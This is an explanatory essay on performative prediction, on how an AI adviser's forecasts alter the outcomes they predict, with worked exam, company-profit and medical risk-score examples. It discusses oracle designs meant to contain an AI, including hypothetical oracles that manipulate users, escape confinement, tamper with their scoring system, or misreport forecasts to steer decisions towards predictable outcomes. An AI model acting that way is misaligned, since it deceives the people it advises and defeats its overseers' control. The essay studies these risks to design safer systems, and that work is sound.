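# Which human response should an AI adviser assume when it predicts the results of its own advice?

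## Why an adviser must assume something about the person it advises

People ask for forecasts in order to act on them, and their actions often change the outcome that was forecast. A patient who hears that an operation is dangerous may refuse it. Drivers who hear that a road is clear may crowd onto it. This problem arises for any adviser, meaning any person or system that gives an answer, a forecast or a recommendation, such as a physician, an airliner's warning computer or a chatbot. The decision maker is the person who receives the answer and acts. The question "what will happen?" has no definite answer until the adviser assumes how the decision maker will respond.

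Economists noticed this difficulty early. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that disturbed the predicted outcome. He thought this ruined economic forecasting, and contrasted forecasts of social events with forecasts of natural ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount this history and add two examples from digital services. When a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty route sends drivers there and fills it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. Machine-learning researchers took up the subject in 2020 under the name performative prediction.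 The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) concentrates on predictions that defeat or fulfil themselves by affecting what they predict.

An adviser ends up with some assumption about how people will respond to its advice, even if it never considers the question. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes suppose that developers train an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions, on historical records. Those records contain no case in which the oracle's own prediction affected the outcome. Two oracles could therefore fit the records equally well even though one predicts what will happen once people have read its answer and the other predicts what would happen without any answer. Training does not determine which one the developers get, and the difference appears only when people start to rely on the system.

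### The exam example

A student asks an AI adviser whether they will pass an exam. The chance of passing is 0.9 if the student studies and 0.5 if not. Without advice, the student studies with probability 0.3. The adviser knows all of this but still cannot answer, because it does not know whether the student will study after hearing its answer.

What it lacks is a response policy: a rule that gives the probability of each action the decision maker may take after each possible answer. Write π(a | m) for the probability that the decision maker takes action a after answer m. If the answer affects the outcome only through the action, the chance of outcome y after answer m is

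P(y | m) = Σₐ π(a | m) × P(y when the decision maker does a).

The student has only two actions, so the probability s of studying fully describes the student's response. The chance of passing is 0.9s + 0.5(1 − s), or 0.5 + 0.4s, so every forecast between 0.5 and 0.9 is correct for some student.

Researchers who study how to pay experts for forecasts call nearly the same object a "decision rule". *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) defines it as a function from the expert's report to a probability for each action. The decision maker chooses this function in advance, an assumption that simplifies the theory. Most advisers have to guess the rule, and the person they advise may never have formulated one.

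The table gives the student's chance of studying and of passing under the assumptions that advisers commonly make.

| What the adviser assumes | Chance of studying | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response: habit continues | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Full compliance with the advice to study | 1 | 0.9 |
| Mixed response: the student follows the advice half the time | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 | 0.76 |
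| Best response, where studying costs the student 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Conditional forecast | left open | 0.9 with study, 0.5 without |
| Self-consistent answer f, where the student studies with probability 1 − f | 0.357 | 0.643 |

Under the fixed-response assumption, behaviour does not depend on the adviser's answer. The adviser may suppose that nobody reads the answer, or that people read it and carry on as usual. Some AI safety researchers would deliberately build in the first supposition by having the system answer as if its answer will stay hidden. The baseline policy is what the decision maker does without the advice, which for the student means studying three times in ten.

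Under the full-compliance assumption, the decision maker carries out the recommendation exactly. The adviser tells a student to study and forecasts 0.9, as if the student will certainly do so. This makes recommendations easier to design, because the calculation only has to include the action, not how the person responds to the advice. But the forecast can easily be far off. If the student ignores the advice, the true figure is 0.62.

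The mixed-response assumption lies between these two. The decision maker follows the recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise reverts to the baseline policy. Researchers who simulate the users of AI advice make similar assumptions. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses a simulator in which a person gives a first response, sees the AI's advice, and then revises the response with some probability. The simulator also predicts the size of any revision, so the revised response may differ from the AI's advice.

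People can follow advice partly in two ways. They can follow it only some of the time, as with a student who either opens the book or does not, and θ measures how often. They can also move part of the way towards it, as someone estimating a number can when they hear another number. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 69 participants made a forecast about a municipal task, looked at advice and forecast again. When they saw recommendations from two AI systems, one labelled enterprise AI and the other personal AI, they gave their own first judgment roughly a third of the weight. The experiment also tested advice adjusted to cancel the personal AI's error. The adjustment would have worked exactly if participants had weighted the two systems equally and ignored their own first judgment. It lowered the average final error compared with unadjusted advice,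 but some error remained. The sample is small and the result covers only numerical estimates, but it shows that an assumption about how people respond can be measurably wrong and still be better than none.

### When following advice and choosing well come apart

The best-response assumption is that the decision maker takes the action that best serves their goals, given the adviser's answer. To apply it, the adviser needs to know what the student wants as well as how exams work. If the student dislikes studying as much as they would dislike a 0.2 drop in their chance of passing, they will study, because studying raises that chance by 0.4. The adviser therefore forecasts a 0.9 chance of passing.

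Full compliance gives the same figure only because the adviser happened to recommend the action that the student would have chosen anyway after seeing the odds. Suppose that studying means giving up several paid shifts and costs the student 0.5. An adviser that assumes full compliance still recommends studying and forecasts 0.9. An adviser that assumes a best response forecasts 0.5, because the gain of 0.4 from studying is less than the cost and the student will go to work. The two assumptions give different forecasts when the recommendation is not the decision maker's own best choice, either because the adviser pursues a different goal (a school that cares about its pass rate, say) or because it misjudges what the action costs.

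A best response also depends on exactly what the adviser says. The adviser might tell the student whose cost is 0.2 only "you will pass with probability 0.9". If the student believes this figure holds whether or not they study, they see nothing to gain from studying, so they don't study and pass with probability 0.5. The announcement, which was correct for a student who studies, removed the reason to study. Hullman et al. (2025) argue that, in experiments on human decisions, a decision problem is well defined only if a rational agent who perfectly perceived the information could use it to identify a best response. An adviser that assumes a best response must give information that meets the same condition, and a single overall probability often doesn't.

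A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each action the decision maker might take. For example, a student might have a 0.9 chance of passing with study and 0.5 without. The student can weigh the difference of 0.4 against the time and effort of studying, which the adviser need not know. Neither number depends on how likely the student is to study, so the adviser can give both without assuming a response policy. But the two numbers alone don't give the overall probability that this student will pass. A university that wants to know how many places to keep for resits needs that probability, and whoever calculates it must assume a response policy.

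### An answer that alters its own truth

So far the student's response has depended on the advice in simple ways. Now take a student whom good news relaxes. Told "you will pass with probability f", this student studies with probability 1 − f. The chance of passing becomes

0.9(1 − f) + 0.5f = 0.9 − 0.4f.

If the adviser announces the habit forecast of 0.62, the student studies with probability 0.38 and the true chance is 0.652. If it announces 0.9, the student is unlikely to study and the true chance drops to 0.54. The only forecast that stays correct after the student reacts is the solution of f = 0.9 − 0.4f, which is about 0.643. A forecast that stays correct after people hear it and react is a self-consistent answer. Mathematicians call it a fixed point, because the rule that turns announcements into outcomes gives back the same number.

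Requiring a forecast to be self-consistent gives the adviser no information about the student. The adviser must already know that this student studies with probability 1 − f before it can solve for f. There can also be more than one self-consistent forecast. Rubi and Johannes describe a highly trusted oracle that predicts stock prices. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise; if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Economists proved in the 1950s that self-consistent forecasts exist under certain conditions, but did not address how to find them efficiently.

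To find a self-consistent answer, an adviser has to consider a candidate, predict the person's reaction, and adjust. Some language-model assistants already run a similar loop to find answers that will please the user. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the assistant writes a draft, predicts how the user will reply, and revises the draft if it expects the user to be dissatisfied, up to a fixed number of revisions. The user sees only the last version. The exam adviser is looking for an answer that will stay true rather than one that will please, but both searches require a model of the person's response.

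### Learning that someone studied and making them study

The figures 0.9 and 0.5 could describe either what happened to past students who did and did not study, or what would happen to this student if they did or did not study. In the first case, the adviser conditions on an action, which means it updates its forecast after learning that someone took the action. In the second, it predicts the result of intervening, which means bringing the action about. Statisticians write P(y | x) for the chance of y given that x was observed, and P(y | do(x)) for the chance of y if somebody makes x happen.

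The two can differ. Suppose that 30 per cent of students are keen and always study, the rest never do, and the adviser cannot tell which kind it is advising. Keen students pass with probability 0.9 when they study and would pass with probability 0.8 if they stopped. The others pass with probability 0.5 and would pass with probability 0.6 if they started. In the school's records, the pass rate is 0.9 among those who studied and 0.5 among those who did not, as in the original example. Yet studying adds only 0.1 to any student's chance of passing. If every student took the advice to study, the pass rate would be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69, well below 0.9. A student who values avoiding study as much as a 0.2 increase in the chance of passing would do better not to study.

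This change does not affect the forecast of 0.62, which is based on habit. If the same people keep studying as before, the records describe them correctly. An adviser can therefore rely on historical data for years without error as long as its advice changes nobody's behaviour, and then start making errors once people respond to it. In the exam example, the figures 0.9 and 0.5 are interventional, as are the probabilities in the general formula above.

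Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, gives two examples of what goes wrong when a decision maker conditions on an action instead of treating it as an intervention. People who visit the doctor are more often seriously ill than people who do not, so a patient might avoid the doctor in order to be healthy. A falling barometer precedes storms, so someone might tamper with the barometer to prevent one. Pearl concludes that a rational agent should calculate expected utility from the probability of each outcome had the agent performed the action, not from ordinary conditional probability. Philosophers have argued for decades about cases where the right choice seems to depend on this distinction. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, think much of the argument is misplaced and that the two camps mostly differ over whether to condition on an event or on an action that brings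 the event about.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) apply the same notation to the announcement. They call a forecast F correct when F = P(Y | do(F)), meaning that F matches the distribution of outcomes that results from issuing F. If the forecast doesn't affect events, this is the ordinary idea of a forecast that matches the truth. If it does, the definition is the general form of the exam equation f = 0.9 − 0.4f.

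### Prediction, recommendation and reward

Discussions of advice often fail to distinguish between what the adviser should predict, what it should recommend, and what it is rewarded for. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates the need for accuracy from the desire to steer events towards a particular outcome. Reward should also be treated separately, because an adviser that learns from a score, or is paid according to one, will tend to do whatever raises the score.

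The standard way to reward a forecaster is a proper scoring rule. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it, a scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes Q can never expect a higher score from reporting some other forecast P. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Let f be the forecast chance of passing, and let y be 1 if the student passes and 0 if not. Two strictly proper rules are in wide use:

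- Log score: ln f if the student passes, ln(1 − f) if the student fails.
- Brier score: −(f − y)².

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system" because the scoring method was easier to study than the weather, and he proposed a score that would give them no reason to do so. If the forecast probability is f and the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is −(f − q)² − q(1 − q). The first term penalizes misreporting and vanishes when f = q. The second measures how uncertain the event is, which a weather forecaster cannot change because a forecast doesn't affect the weather. John McCarthy, who published on the measurement of forecasts in 1956, stated this condition explicitly in an assumption quoted by Boeken and colleagues, that neither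 the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event.

Advice breaks that assumption, because q now depends on f. In the earlier example of the student who relaxes at good news, an adviser whose goal is to predict correctly announces 0.643. An adviser whose only goal is to get the student through the exam does best to announce 0. The alarmed student then studies for certain and passes with probability 0.9, so the announcement is far too low. An adviser that maximises its expected Brier score announces about 0.611. The true chance of passing is then about 0.656, so the report is too low by more than four percentage points. Announcing 0.611 instead of 0.643 frightens the student into studying a little more, which makes a pass more likely and the result easier to predict. This gain in predictability slightly outweighs the penalty for misreporting.

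The exam is one case of a wider problem. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome zero probability. In their simulations with a rule equivalent to the Brier score, errors above 5 to 10 per cent were common.

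Correct prediction does not guarantee a good result either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always efficiently find predictions that stay well calibrated even though they influence the outcomes, but that such predictions are "not always desirable". *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes medical models that still rank patients correctly by risk while the treatment decisions based on them do harm.

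Some advisers also have a stake in the decision, like a tutor who sells revision courses and wants every student to think studying is essential. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules meant to keep such experts truthful. But the accuracy reward alone can give an adviser a stake, even when it makes conditional forecasts. Suppose studying costs a student 0.5 in missed shifts. Honest forecasts of 0.9 with studying and 0.5 without it show a gain of only 0.4, so the student goes to work. The adviser is left predicting a 50/50 outcome, with an expected Brier score of −0.25. If it reports 0.9 and 0.3 instead, the apparent gain rises to 0.6, the student studies, and the adviser's expected score rises to −0.09. The student is worse off, but nobody finds out that 0.3 was false, because only the honest forecast of 0.9 can be checked. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson,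 2024) identifies the general pattern, which is that an adviser that optimises for accuracy has an incentive to push the decision maker towards whichever action has the more predictable result.

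## An AI that answers as if nobody will read the answer

Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his reasons was that the institute had neglected what he called "tool AI". He took Google Maps as the model. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. Drivers can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings, and the program gains nothing whichever they choose. In general, a tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and explains the calculation to the user. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

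Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that "just make suggestions" is easy to say but hard to program. The program would have to work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of each plan, search a vast number of plans, and explain the chosen one to a person who may be unable to check it. If it chose explanations by their results, it would be choosing words for their effect on the user. Yudkowsky took an example from a reader's comment, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and close, because it predicts that the patient will despair and commit suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky did not rule out tool AI, but thought that building it safely would take much the same skills as building a safe agent.

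Karnofsky had earlier sketched the tool as a short program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the action with the best score. Another participant in the debate pointed out that the prediction step was ambiguous, since the program could predict what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the program prints it. The first prediction assumes full compliance, while the second depends on how the user would respond to the advice.

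The comments on Karnofsky's post also included a simpler suggestion. An oracle could calculate what would happen if it immediately printed a blank sheet of paper, and give that as its answer. This is the strictest form of the fixed-response assumption. The forecast may be wrong once people read it, so the commenter suggested that the oracle could also calculate the future with its answer included, and attach a warning if the two results differed by more than a set amount. For the student who relaxes at good news, the two results are 0.62 and 0.652, so a threshold of five percentage points would produce no warning. Unlike the blank-paper forecast, this safeguard requires the student's response policy.

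Ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns from questions paired with recorded answers, comes close to producing an AI that answers as if nobody will read the answer. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) note in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that the recorded answers normally arise independently of the system's output. Once in use, the system continues to behave as if its output had no effect, whether or not it has one. But the answers can stop being independent of the output if developers keep training the system on new records. If traders see a share-price forecast before the market sets the price, the forecast influences the price it is later scored against, and a self-fulfilling forecast gets a perfect score.

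### The counterfactual oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a "counterfactual oracle", an AI whose training rewards it most for giving the blank-paper forecast. As a worst case, they assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one message it could write would lead people to release it from its confinement.

1. Users ask for the value of F, a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months' time.
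2. The oracle produces a report o, which nobody reads yet.
3. A random device decides whether an "erasure event" E takes place. The probability of erasure is small.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read o.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system waits, measures F and pays the oracle S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.

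The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E equals 1 if an erasure takes place and 0 otherwise. Suppose that S is the squared-error score −(F − o)², and write E(F | E) for the expected value of F given an erasure. The oracle's expected reward is

P(E) × [ −(E(F | E) − o)² − Var(F | E) ].

The expression in brackets has the same form as the expected Brier score, but here the report can't change E(F | E) or Var(F | E), because nobody reads it. The oracle does best by setting o = E(F | E), the expected value of F when its answer stays hidden. The adviser that scored best by announcing 0.611 to the relaxed student would score best under this scheme by reporting 0.62, whatever the student would have done on hearing it. The best report is the same whether erasures happen once in ten questions or once in a thousand.

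The scheme also removes the reward for escaping. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains this with a diagram in which one arrow runs from the answer to the world and another from the world to the reward. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, which cuts the second arrow. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody has read the answer, and in that case the first arrow is cut. The oracle therefore never has both a reason to influence the world and a means of doing so.

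The idea does not depend on rewards. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, says that a system trained only to continue a sequence can make the same kind of forecast. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the scheme in machine-learning terms, in which an erasure means that the developers have selected the question for training. They select questions at random after the system has answered, so the training questions are a fair sample of what people really ask, and the system can keep up as those questions change. The outcomes are not a fair sample, because people read the system's answers to the other questions but not to the training questions.

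Training like this is slow. If one question in a hundred leads to an erasure, developers get one training example per hundred questions, and they must go without an answer to the question that produced it.

### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scheme on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When an erasure hid the forecast, company i earned 26 − i. When the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast.

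A fully trained oracle forecasts a profit of 6 for the company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. Once the public reads this, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. A self-consistent forecast x, one that remains true after publication, must satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives 10.5. All three profit figures are defensible, depending on whether the public is assumed to read no forecast, the forecast of 6, or the self-consistent one.

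The network learned only from erased episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke report that its average squared error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the public ones. Under the profit formula, a company that would earn b without a forecast earns 1.3b after an honest one, so the error in a public episode is 0.3b. This error is zero for the last company, which earns nothing either way, and 7.5 for the first, which earns 32.5 instead of 25. If users ask about every company equally often, the average squared error settles at about 19. More training cannot reduce it, because the network already forecasts the hidden-answer profit perfectly.

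The experiment confirms the algebra on a toy problem in which the experimenters wrote the public's reaction themselves. It doesn't measure how much real investors would change a real company's profits, so it doesn't provide an estimate of a counterfactual oracle's error in practice.

The forecasts would still be good enough for some purposes, such as ranking companies. An investor who sees an honest forecast for every company can rank them correctly, because publication raises every company's profit by the same proportion. Publishing forecasts for only some companies can change the ranking. If the oracle publishes a forecast of 20 for one company, that company earns 26 and overtakes a company that received no forecast and earns 24.

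### Short answers that everyone reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers its operators believe are safe. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no", neither of which is likely to persuade anyone to release the system. The oracle must maximise only the reward for its current answer, because a series of harmless answers could add up to a harmful message. Splitting one answer between two oracles carries the same risk. If operators think five bits is the longest safe message, they shouldn't get a ten-bit answer by asking two oracles for five bits each, unless they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

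Since people always read the answer, the oracle's reward depends partly on how they respond to it. Suppose users ask which share on a list will do best over the next week. They trade on the answer, then reward the oracle according to how high its chosen share ranks at the end of the week. If the answer attracts buyers, their purchases may raise the share's price and make the answer correct.

The authors therefore recommend asking questions whose answers do not affect the outcome. In *Capital Markets and Oracles* (2026), Levmore gives the example of icebergs, which do not respond to a captain's warning. An adviser can forecast an iceberg's position without considering what the crew will do, but it must consider the crew's response when it forecasts whether the ship will hit the iceberg.

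They also allow questions that are "top answer preserving". The oracle chooses from a list of permitted answers, including a blank one. A question meets the condition if the same answer has the highest expected reward whether the oracle leaves the page blank or people read what it says. A low-bandwidth oracle then gives the same answer as a counterfactual one, so the fixed-response assumption doesn't change which answer is chosen.

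Suppose that the permitted answers for the relaxed student are "pass" and "fail", that a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and that the student treats the answers as forecasts of 1 and 0. With a blank page, the student passes with probability 0.62, so "pass" is the better answer. If the student reads "pass", they stop studying and pass with probability 0.5. If they read "fail", they study and fail with probability only 0.1. "Pass" is still the better answer, so the question is top answer preserving, but the chance that "pass" proves correct has dropped from 0.62 to 0.5. The condition therefore protects a user who wants to know only which result is more likely, but not one who wants its probability.

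The condition fails when the oracle can make an unlikely answer true by giving it. Suppose users ask which of the 26 companies will earn most, and a company's profit rises by 30 per cent if the oracle names it. With a blank page, the answer is the first company, which earns 25. But the sixth company, which would have earned 20, earns 26 if named, and so becomes the correct answer. Any of the top six companies would come first if named. The oracle would be choosing the winner, and the reward for a correct answer gives it no reason to choose the first company over the sixth.

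Low-bandwidth oracles can handle some questions that make no sense unless people act on the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a funder who asks which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. The funder could pay for the suggested project and for another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its suggestion did. Hiding the answer would not work here, because the funder must pay for the suggested project before anyone can grade the advice.

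### What the hidden-answer forecast leaves out

A counterfactual oracle's forecast differs from the outcome by exactly the effect of publishing it. The error is small when the advice changes little, but when the advice changes a great deal, the forecast can describe a future that its readers will prevent or surpass. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) makes this objection to a simple reading of recent proposals for "Scientist AI", systems meant to predict without pursuing goals. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise "nobody learns the answer" is false. If the outcome depends on what that person then believes, Heitzig argues, the forecast "describes the wrong world".

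The objection is weaker when the forecast serves as a warning. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to be self-defeating. If an oracle forecasts that 300 houses will flood if nobody reads its answer, the town has a reason to build a barrier, and the forecast has served its purpose even if fewer houses then flood. But the town cannot use that figure to work out how many houses a barrier would save, or how many beds to prepare for people who still have to leave their homes. Similarly, a student whose exam adviser reports 0.62 learns what to expect from their present habits, but not how much they would gain from studying.

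Users could ask directly about the effect of an action, but then somebody has to take that action even when the answer stays hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the question "will this medical treatment work". The oracle learns to answer it usefully only if doctors give the treatment even after the answer is erased. If they would give it only on the oracle's recommendation, no patients are treated in the erased cases, so there is no result to grade the answer against. Doctors could agree in advance to treat patients in those cases anyway, but some patients would then get a treatment that no oracle had endorsed.

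The grading system also has to stay out of the oracle's reach, and hiding the answer from people does not ensure that. The forum post on random training episodes lists several ways this could fail, including a hostile government or another AI taking control of the training signal. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score, and that a sufficiently capable oracle might find a way to tamper with it.

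### When people ask another oracle

Users whose answer is erased have an obvious reason to ask again, but doing so breaks the scheme. Suppose they ask a second oracle and read its reply. The first oracle then learns to forecast E(F | E₁), the result when its own answer is hidden, although its users want E(F | E₁, E₂), the result when both answers are hidden. For the company that would earn 6, a second oracle's public forecast of 6 raises the profit to 7.8, so the first oracle learns to report 7.8. If users ask again after half of the erasures, it learns to report 6.9. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a rule that nobody may repeat a question after an erasure.

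Such a rule would be hard to keep. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want answers to all their questions, and to ask the same question again in different words. The answer to a related question can also reveal much of a hidden answer.

Separate organisations can cause the problem without repeating anything. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own answer is hidden but takes the other's public answer into account. If each lab independently hides one answer in a hundred, then in 99 per cent of the first oracle's training examples on shared questions, people have read the second oracle's forecast. A comment on the post about random training episodes suggests, as a partial cure, that the labs use the same random draw and hide their answers together, but every organisation with an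 influential forecasting system would have to join.

An oracle could try to avoid the influence of its own answer by forecasting what would happen if it did not exist, but this does not necessarily work. Rubi and Johannes object that people who have an important question and no oracle will probably build one and ask it. The first oracle must therefore predict its replacement's answer. If the replacement also forecasts a world without itself, it must predict the answer of a further replacement, and so on.

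Take the company that would earn 6. If the public reacts to a replacement as it would to the original, an oracle that expects no replacement forecasts 6, and one that expects a replacement to announce 6 forecasts 7.8. If it expects the replacement to reason the same way and announce 7.8, it forecasts 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. Another step gives about 9.53, and further steps approach 10.5, the self-consistent forecast. An oracle designed to ignore the public's response therefore ends up including it in full, and when several forecasts are self-consistent, nobody has chosen which one it should give.

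How serious this is depends on how likely people are to find a replacement. Hardly anyone would build a new AI system to answer a question about one student's exam, but several systems may already be answering questions about semiconductor prices.

A reader of Rubi and Johannes's essay replied that the oracle could assume that it exists but that nobody can ever read any oracle's answer. People in that world would gain nothing by building a second oracle, and the world would otherwise resemble the real one more closely than a world in which oracles are impossible. Another reader objected that developers can use a random device to stop this oracle from giving an answer, but not to stop every oracle from ever giving one. They would therefore have to get the system to reason correctly about a situation that never appears in its training.

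*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reaches a similar position for AI models that predict what would follow from a described situation. It recommends describing a world in which nobody sees the model's predictions and any other predictive AI is either absent or ignored. It eventually concludes that the described world should probably contain no powerful AI at all. Rubi and Johannes think forecasts of a world like that would help with only some questions. Such a forecast might contain good research on AI safety, but it would be little help in working out how to delay the release of a dangerous system. They also doubt that anyone can define an oracle precisely, since people and simple trading programs make self-fulfilling predictions too.

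Their own alternative is for the oracle to forecast what happens when people consult a simple stand-in that always gives the same probabilities. This stops the chain after one step, but the answer depends on which stand-in the developers choose, so they are now making an assumption about what the reader heard instead of one about the reader. For the company that would earn 6, the forecast is 4.2 if the stand-in always announces 0 and 10.2 if it always announces 10.

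Holtman proposes a variant in which real users always see the answer. The system erases the answer only in the "planning world", the model it uses to select its answer, where people always see a blank screen. Real users no longer lose an answer whenever the system needs a training example, so they have no erased question to ask again. But the chain of oracles can still arise inside the model, and Holtman warns that the answers become harder to use if the people there routinely turn to a second oracle when the screen is blank.

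The variant also has to learn how people behave when they see a blank screen, even if its records contain no such cases. Holtman suggests using cases in which people asked the oracle about something else, so the answer didn't help with the present question. An exam adviser might look at students who asked only about the weather. But those students may differ from the ones who ask about their exam, just as students who choose to study may differ from those who don't. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures avoid that bias because chance alone decides which students go without an answer.

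## Medical risk scores and the treatment they take for granted

Developers of medical risk scores usually produce by accident the kind of forecast that designers of a counterfactual oracle get by deliberately hiding its answers. They collect the records of past patients, note who died or had a heart attack, and fit a model that estimates the risk for new patients with similar characteristics. Doctors treated many of those past patients, without seeing the score, so the estimate is correct for new patients only if doctors go on treating as they did before. This is the fixed-response assumption, with past medical practice as the baseline policy. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) points out that using such a score to choose a treatment is contradictory, because the score already depends on which treatment past doctors chose.

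### A 12 per cent risk that becomes 20 per cent

Suppose that a group of similar patients would have a 20 per cent risk of a heart attack without treatment, that treatment halves the risk, and that doctors have been treating 80 per cent of them. The records will show a risk of

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%.

A model trained on these records correctly predicts a risk of 12 per cent. A hospital then adopts the model and tells doctors to treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 15 per cent. These patients are below that threshold, so doctors stop treating them and their risk rises to 20 per cent. The rule would have worked if the hospital had applied it to the risk without treatment, because all of these patients would then have qualified.

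The example contains three different risks, and each answers a different clinical question:

- Risk under usual care (12 per cent) tells a hospital how many heart attacks to expect if nothing changes.
- Risk if untreated (20 per cent) tells a doctor what will happen to this patient without the treatment.
- Risk under a named treatment plan, such as starting the drug today (10 per cent), tells the doctor what will happen if the patient follows that plan.

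A doctor deciding whether to treat needs the second and third figures, because the first is an average of the two, weighted by how often other doctors treated similar patients in the past.

The differences can be large in real data. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) analyses data on 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis, some of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, the estimated risk of dying within ten years was about 43 per cent if transplants remained as available as they had been, and 59 to 62 per cent, depending on the method of estimation, if nobody received one. The chance of dying before getting a transplant was 34 per cent, which is the relevant figure for a patient who asks whether a kidney will come in time. The paper presents its model, which uses only age and type of dialysis, as an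 illustration. It also cites a review of 16 models that predicted death on dialysis. For five of them, the published papers did not explain how transplants had been handled, so readers cannot tell which of these risks the models estimate.

British general practitioners face the same problem with QRISK3, which estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years and helps doctors decide whether to prescribe statins. Its developers studied people who were not taking statins at the start, but did not account for those who began taking them later. A person's score may therefore be low partly because similar people went on to take statins. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) note in *Treatment Drop-in* that doctors who offer treatment to people with high scores are implicitly interpreting those scores as risks without treatment.

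### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the records was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had sent them home because of their low scores, they would have lost the care that kept those scores low, and their risk would have been much higher than average.

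The project avoided this mistake, although it meant giving up its most accurate models. AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients, is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, neural networks reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers knew how to correct the networks for asthma, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let them change the weight on asthma by hand.

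Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate but still readable model to 14,199 patients from the project, and asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that the last two, like asthma, had led to earlier or more aggressive care. They suggest that experts delete such terms or redraw them. Deleting the asthma term gives asthmatic patients the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients, which is still too low if the hospital plans to send them home. Experts who redraw it have to supply the right number themselves, because the records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care.

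A more systematic fix would be to include treatment as an input to the model and compare the risk with and without it. The 2024 paper by van Geloven and colleagues shows how this can go wrong with PREDICT, a New Zealand model. Its developers used the records of more than 400,000 people to estimate the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model gives a risk of 11 per cent. If the user changes only the medication entry, from yes to no, the predicted risk drops to 8 per cent.

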